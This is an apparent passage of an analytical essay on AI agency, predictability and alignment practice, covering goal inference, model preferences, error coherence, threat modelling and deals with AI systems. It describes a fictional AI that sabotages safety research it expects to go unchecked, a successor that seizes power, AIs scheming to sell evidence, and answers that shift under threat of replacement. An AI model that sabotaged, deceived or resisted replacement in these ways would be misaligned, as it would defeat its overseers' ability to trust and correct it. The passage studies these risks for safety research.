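The example also shows that agency doesn't depend on predictability. The medical AI is defined as an ideal agent, with a clear goal and no errors, but the forecaster still can't predict its choice. If she could read its world model, she could predict the choice with certainty, and the AI would still be the same agent. Knowing a model's goal would therefore be much more useful for forecasting if the forecaster could also read the model's beliefs from its internal activity, as Arghal and colleagues tried to do with maps of a grid.

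### What a capable agent must have learned

Researchers might be able to recover some of an agent's world model from its behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals requiring many steps must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. The proof also provides a method for extracting this knowledge by giving the agent goals and watching what it does.

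Suppose a robot has a stiff button that works 70% of the time. We ask it to press the button ten times and let it choose what counts as success, either the button working at most r times or more than r times. Its first action must show which it chose. If r is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance of success, so a good robot will choose it. If r is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so the robot will switch. We can infer from the switch at 7 out of 10 that the button works about 70% of the time, and longer series of presses give a finer estimate.

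For real agents, the precision depends on how competent they are. Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a given result, n the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ its maximum failure rate compared with a perfect agent. Then:

error in the extracted probability ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals with 51 steps and about 0.01 for goals with 5,001 steps. In tests on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But an agent that aims only at the next result need not have learned the environment's probabilities, and nothing about them can be extracted from its choices.

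This is encouraging for forecasters, because the more capable an agent is, the more precisely they can infer what it knows from its behaviour. But the theorem assumes that the agent can observe its environment completely and that the environment's rules don't change. It proves that the agent's policy contains the information, and Richens and colleagues stress that it doesn't show the agent uses this information to plan.

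It also wouldn't resolve the medical example. The method extracts how likely each result is after each action, and the two world models give the same probabilities. They differ on what would happen if something other than the treatment changed a patient's blood pressure. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can pursue any goal in a familiar environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but needs such causal knowledge to adapt to a changed environment. So even if a system has a very accurate world model in their sense, its developers may still be unsure how it will react to an unfamiliar change.

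### Do language models have stable preferences?

Everything so far takes for granted that there is a stable goal to know about. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for one in 23 language models. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ_x and a spread σ_x, chosen to fit the answers as well as possible:

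P(the model prefers x to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average utility is 1 point higher than y's and both have a spread of 1, the model should prefer x about 76% of the time.

Such utilities fitted the answers of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Some preferences were disturbing; for example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

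That last figure depends heavily on wording. One reader reran part of the experiment and got a ratio of about 6 to 1 with the original question. When the question stated that saving the people in one option meant the people in the other would die, the ratio fell to 1.7 to 1. Mazeika replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world. But he agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason first also brought the ratios much closer to 1.

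A stable ranking may also have no influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the choice experiment with seven newer models and predicted 94% of the answers they had held back. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would bring about an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which kind of outcome each one was written for.

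| What changed in the request | How often judges preferred the first kind of entry |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to work hard instead of none | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" instead of "you are skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when urged to, so the tasks left room for improvement, but the prospect of an outcome they preferred made no detectable difference. The prospect of harmful outcomes did make their writing worse, which suggests that the models process the consequences and react to some of them. Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. They also cite earlier work in which models' preferences predicted the donation advice they gave and which requests they refused. Writing quality may be an especially hard test, since a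 model that already does its best regardless of the outcome can't improve.

A utility function that predicts 94% of a model's answers to one type of question predicts almost nothing about how hard the model works, which is a small example of Shah's worry. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which choices changed with the order of the options, the character the model was playing and the way the question was asked. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) reports that the values an agent acts on can differ from those of the language model inside it. The agent's values change with the software around the model, and change even more when someone adds instructions meant to steer them. Developers who want to use goals to predict behavior should therefore attribute them to the whole agent, including its instructions and tools, and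 check them in more than one kind of task.

### Systematic or scattered errors?

If a model had a stable but unintended goal, its failures should point in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether they do. They ran models many times on the same tasks and split the total error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much the results differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of the error due to variance. It is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose mistakes cancel out on average.

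Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more scattered their errors were. This was also true across runs on the same question, so it was not just because hard questions take longer. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions there was a weak trend toward more scattered errors. The researchers concluded that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

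*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A simple case supports this. Suppose a programming agent passes a check in a share p of its runs, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The error is then 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so here it equals p. An agent that passes 10% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.1, and one that passes 90% of the time has 0.9, so on this check the better agent counts as more incoherent. One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that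 the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion, because the tasks had clear right answers and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training had not rewarded anything else. If a model had learned to please the engineer instead of judging the code, this would show only on tasks where the two aims lead to different answers. Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate where developers have trained a model on a badly specified goal, and they recommend more research on that problem. The finding about long tasks is the most solid part of the study, although averaging several attempts reduced the scatter, and newer agents may be better at noticing and correcting their own mistakes.

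Scattered errors don't show that an AI has no goal. If an archer's arrows land all around the bullseye, we can still tell what she was aiming at. The goal description is doubtful only if the AI's choices don't cluster around any goal, or if the goal they cluster around changes whenever someone rephrases the question.

This problem is different from the one in the objection from predictability. A slot machine is erratic, but its owner can still predict its monthly takings very accurately without ascribing any goal to it. If AI agents turned out to have no stable goals, we would have good reason to stop explaining their behaviour by goals, because goals would predict it badly. Developers would probably also find such agents harder to predict in new situations.

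## Which alignment practices need an AI to be an agent, and does predictability spoil them?

Much AI safety work doesn't depend on whether AI systems are agents. A developer can block a model's internet access, or remove instructions for making weapons from its training data, without assuming anything about its goals. But security teams try to work out what a system would do next to get what it wants, researchers propose to pay AI systems for good behaviour, and users ask them for their reasons. If the objection from predictability is right, these last three practices should make less sense as forecasts of AI systems' choices improve.

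### Two assistants with the same forecast

Suppose an AI assistant looks after a company's servers. When a server runs short of memory, the assistant can restart it at once, which interrupts whatever is running, or wait until midnight. The operators know from thousands of runs that the assistant nearly always restarts the server at once. They then tell the assistant what the server is doing and count again how often it chooses an immediate restart. The table shows two possible results.

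| What the server is doing | Responsive assistant restarts at once | Fixed assistant restarts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing important | 99% | 99% |
| Calculating the staff's wages | 1% | 99% |
| Rehearsing the wage calculation with made-up data | 99% | 99% |

An operator who knows these figures can forecast either assistant with 99% accuracy in every row. But if interrupting the real wage calculation costs $10,000, telling the responsive assistant about the wages cuts the average loss from $9,900 to $100, while telling the fixed assistant saves nothing.

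The last row helps rule out a simpler explanation, that the responsive assistant follows a rule never to restart during a wage calculation. An assistant that avoids harmful interruptions should restart when the data are made up. This test applies the idea that an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

The fixed assistant resembles a motion-sensitive light switch, Chai and Railton's example of a system with very little agency. But it may still have a goal the operators haven't thought of. If it stopped restarting servers when restarts freed no memory, freeing memory would be a plausible goal, and the operators would have been varying stakes that didn't affect that goal.

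### Threat modelling

Threat modelling means starting from what an adversary wants and working out which steps would help it. *Making deals with early schemers*, published in June 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a fictional AI called CoCo-Q that wants power but knows it is too weak to seize it. CoCo-Q does most of what people ask but quietly sabotages safety research that they can't easily check. It never attempts a takeover, but its more capable successor attempts one and succeeds.

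Someone who forecast CoCo-Q's behaviour from its visible record would correctly predict another day of useful work. Knowing its goal would give them reason to also look for ways a weak AI could help a stronger one, such as writing insecure software or interfering with its successor's training. Forecasts based on the goal are reliable only if the goal persists from task to task. If CoCo-Q wanted power when it wrote code but only good marks when it did research, a security team could infer little about its behaviour in one task from its behaviour in the other.

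A developer who could rerun CoCo-Q in any situation would have less need to know its goal, since she could see each act of sabotage in advance. But she would still have to think of the situations to test, and knowing the goal would help her choose them. She wants a threat model to give her good forecasts, so getting them shouldn't make the threat model pointless.

### Offers and agreements

Redwood Research proposes offering AIs like CoCo-Q a deal. The AI would demonstrate that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging research and report security holes. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, since an AI can't sign a contract itself. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had kept its side. An AI with a good chance of taking over would probably refuse, but one that expects a more capable model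 to replace it soon may have no better option.

A later post, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, requires only that an AI behave better when people offer it a deal and be sensitive to whether they keep their word. Rocks and calculators fail the first condition because they don't respond to offers. Ants will follow a trail of honey, but they fail the second condition because they will follow the next trail just as readily if someone takes the honey away, so nobody loses anything by cheating them. Neither condition mentions consciousness. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that an AI only has to act as if it can make deals.

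Whether an offer is worth making depends on a forecast of the response:

expected gain = (p₁ − p₀) × V − p₁ × C

Here p₁ is the probability that the AI reveals its sabotage if it receives the offer, and p₀ is the probability that it does so without the offer. V is the revelation's value to the developer, and C is the payment, which she makes only if the AI reveals something. Suppose V is $1,000,000, C is $100,000, and the offer raises the probability from 5% to 45%. The expected gain is $400,000 − $45,000, or $355,000. If the offer leaves the probability at 5%, the developer loses $5,000 on average. A developer with no idea how the AI will respond can't tell which case she is in, though she might make the offer anyway as an experiment to learn how to forecast the AI's response.

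Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind with Claude 3 Opus. According to Transformer, they gave the model a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time. But the money made no more difference than an offer to take its objections to Fish, who works on model welfare, which suggests that the payment itself added nothing.

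The AI also has to forecast what people will do. Suppose it would accept a certain payment of $100,000 and cares only about the average amount it can expect. The less it trusts the developer, the more she has to offer:

| Chance of payment, as the AI sees it | Payment needed | Developer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 | $355,000 |
| 25% | $400,000 | $220,000 |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | −$50,000 |

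In the last row, the deal fails because the AI cannot trust the developer. Redwood Research considers such mistrust the main obstacle to deals, and adds that implausibly large offers may increase it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes payments as more promising when the AI can check them at once and people can't take them back, and describes promises by the AI that nobody can verify as a bigger problem. A confession of sabotage takes only one run of a model, but a promise not to seize power is of little use unless nearly every copy keeps it.

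Being easy to predict can hurt an AI that is bargaining. A developer could try an offer on a thousand copies to find the lowest payment they accept, or read a copy's confession and then pay nothing. An AI that foresaw this would have reason to refuse even a genuine offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* warns that people may struggle to gain an AI's trust in negotiations because it is in such a poor position to know what is true. Transformer reports a proposal that companies mark genuine offers with a credible sign of honesty and compensate AIs that they deceive in safety tests. These problems are serious for deals, but they arise because the AI's response depends on what it stands to gain or lose, so they don't apply to the fixed assistant, whose trust nobody needs to win.

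Forecasts of how an AI will respond to an offer also have to include unwelcome responses. Transformer points out that an AI offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming might start scheming to have evidence to sell.

### Asking for reasons

Asking a system why it did something is useful if the reason it gives bears on what it does. "I waited because the server was calculating wages" passes this test for the responsive assistant, which would not have waited if the data had been made up. The fixed assistant could print "I restarted because nothing important was running", but the operators know it restarts during wage calculations too.

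When somebody gives us a reason, we can consider the reason itself or explain why they hold it. Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, take an example from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge's fiancé is missing, and she finds a ring she had given him in another man's room. She shows it to her fiancé's father as evidence of foul play, but he attributes her suspicion to "female intuition" without considering why the ring was there. Marušić and White use the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between an informant, who tells us something, and a source of information, whose behaviour we treat as evidence.

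With software too, predictability can make a statement worthless as evidence without making the reason in it a bad one. Suppose a coding assistant warns that a program will crash because a certain list may be empty, and it gives the same warning about every program. The user could have predicted the warning with certainty, so its appearance is no evidence of a fault. But the list may still be empty, and the user can check.

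### Managing someone or reasoning with them

Arguably, predicting someone's choices changes how we relate to them, even if it doesn't stop them from being an agent. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment* contrasts two attitudes to other people. When we take the participant attitude, we are involved with someone, expect some goodwill from them, and feel resentment or gratitude depending on how they act. When we take the objective attitude, we see them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained", and we can fight or negotiate with them but only pretend to reason with them.

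That sounds much like what AI developers do. They train, monitor and correct a model, and when they ask for its reasons, they often want to know whether it is safe. An opponent can say that developers are then treating its supposed reasons as just more monitoring data.

For Strawson, however, we take the objective attitude to someone because they are deranged, for instance, or very young, not because we can predict them. We can also take it to ordinary adults for a while, as an aid to policy or a rest from the strains of involvement. Strawson asked whether we should stop resenting and thanking people if determinism is true. If it is true, it applies to everybody's behaviour, so it can't be what distinguishes the people we treat objectively. Parents mix the participant and objective attitudes towards a child and gradually shift the balance, and Strawson finds it grotesque to suppose that the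 child's behaviour becomes less determined as they do so. One could still refuse to take the participant attitude to an AI system on the ground that it has neither goodwill nor ill will, but that ground would be just as good if nobody could predict the system.

Suppose your partner has betrayed your trust and promises not to do so again. You could believe them, or you could consider what kind of person they are and estimate a 60% chance that they will keep their word. Marušić and White argue that if you settle the question by the estimate, you leave no room for believing your partner. In *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, Marušić tells Marshall that there is something wrong with looking at people, ourselves included, as objects of prediction.

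The argument is most convincing when people apply it to themselves, like the marathon runner who would be wrong to treat her own training as a matter of chance. But Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, see no such mistake in forecasting whether a politician will enter an election, although that is the politician's decision. Hieronymi's distinction between what someone will do and what to do points to the same conclusion, since an onlooker can predict what someone will do without settling for anyone what to do.

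So the complaint about the 60% estimate concerns what one partner owes the other. A stranger could make the same estimate without doing wrong, and the partner it describes would still have to decide whether to be faithful. Marušić and White also accept that an objective attitude is sometimes right.

Part of this carries over to AI systems whatever their moral standing. A developer who looks only at how often a model's warnings are right may miss a good argument in one of them, which is a loss to the developer even if the model feels nothing. Threat modelling and deals don't require the participant attitude, since Strawson allows us to fight and negotiate without it. Whether dismissing a model's reasons would insult it, or breaking a promise to it would wrong it, depends on whether the model is the kind of being that people can wrong. Pan told Transformer that if AIs had moral status, people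 would have an additional reason to make deals with them, because people would care about the AIs getting some of what they want.

### The costs of getting it wrong

People who treat the fixed assistant as responsive waste their messages and incentives, and may trust it to respect stakes that don't affect what it does. A company could make the same mistake when it offers a model a deal. Redwood Research warns that a model that hadn't been sabotaging anything might agree for no particular reason, or that a model might agree but not act on the agreement in other conversations. The company would then get nothing in return for what it gave the model, and would be in more danger than before if it had relaxed its monitoring.

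The opposite error is to miss the agency of something that looks like a tool. Crook argues in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that we recognise agents mainly by signs such as a body, self-initiated movement and coherent behaviour over time. A video recommender has no body and does nothing until someone opens the app. But if developers have trained it to maximise watching time, it pursues that goal effectively, adapts to each user and plans several recommendations ahead. A runner who would slow down or change route to avoid a growling dog may open the app with no such caution.

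For Crook, this mismatch helps to explain a harm when four conditions hold:

1. A user suffers harm by acting against her own considered goals, such as getting enough sleep.
2. The system behaves as if it were maximising something that depends on her doing so.
3. The harm would have been smaller if the system had lacked its goal-directed abilities.
4. The harm would also have been smaller if she had recognised the system as an agent.

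Crook thinks habitual overuse of video and social media plausibly meets all four conditions, and suggests that clear notices might make users more careful. The fourth condition is the weakest. Crook cites experiments in which describing a system differently changed how people responded to it, but calls this evidence only suggestive. Many people also keep using an app even though they know it is built to keep them watching.

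Someone can predict a system accurately and still make either error. The operators could predict what the fixed assistant would do and still send it useless messages. A user may know that the app will offer her another cooking video at eleven o'clock without realising that it would have offered something else if cooking videos had started to make her stop watching and go to bed.

### Systems that only predict

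Some researchers would rather avoid building agents. In 2025, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in the world. Some existing systems do something similar on a small scale. Chai and Railton note that we don't usually call a program an agent if it only recognises handwritten digits or predicts protein structures.

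The proposal assumes that developers can tell such a system from an agent and keep it from becoming part of one. Telling them apart is difficult because a system can pursue a goal through its answers. For example, a forecast of a bank run could come true if people believed it, and so could a forecast of no run. A system that chose between those forecasts by their effects would be acting on the world. Keeping a predictor from becoming part of an agent is difficult because other software can supply what the predictor lacks. If a program repeatedly queries the predictor for the command most likely to free some memory, and runs each command it gets back, the two together pursue a goal even if the predictor alone does not.

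Developers could look for this by asking about something that has already happened, such as whether a faulty disk caused yesterday's crash. In some trials, they would add that the company will replace the AI system if it answers "yes". That has no bearing on what caused the crash, so a system that only predicts should give the same probability either way. If the probability falls, the system may be considering the consequences of its answer. An unchanged probability is weaker evidence that the system only predicts, because a capable agent might recognise the test and answer as a pure predictor would.
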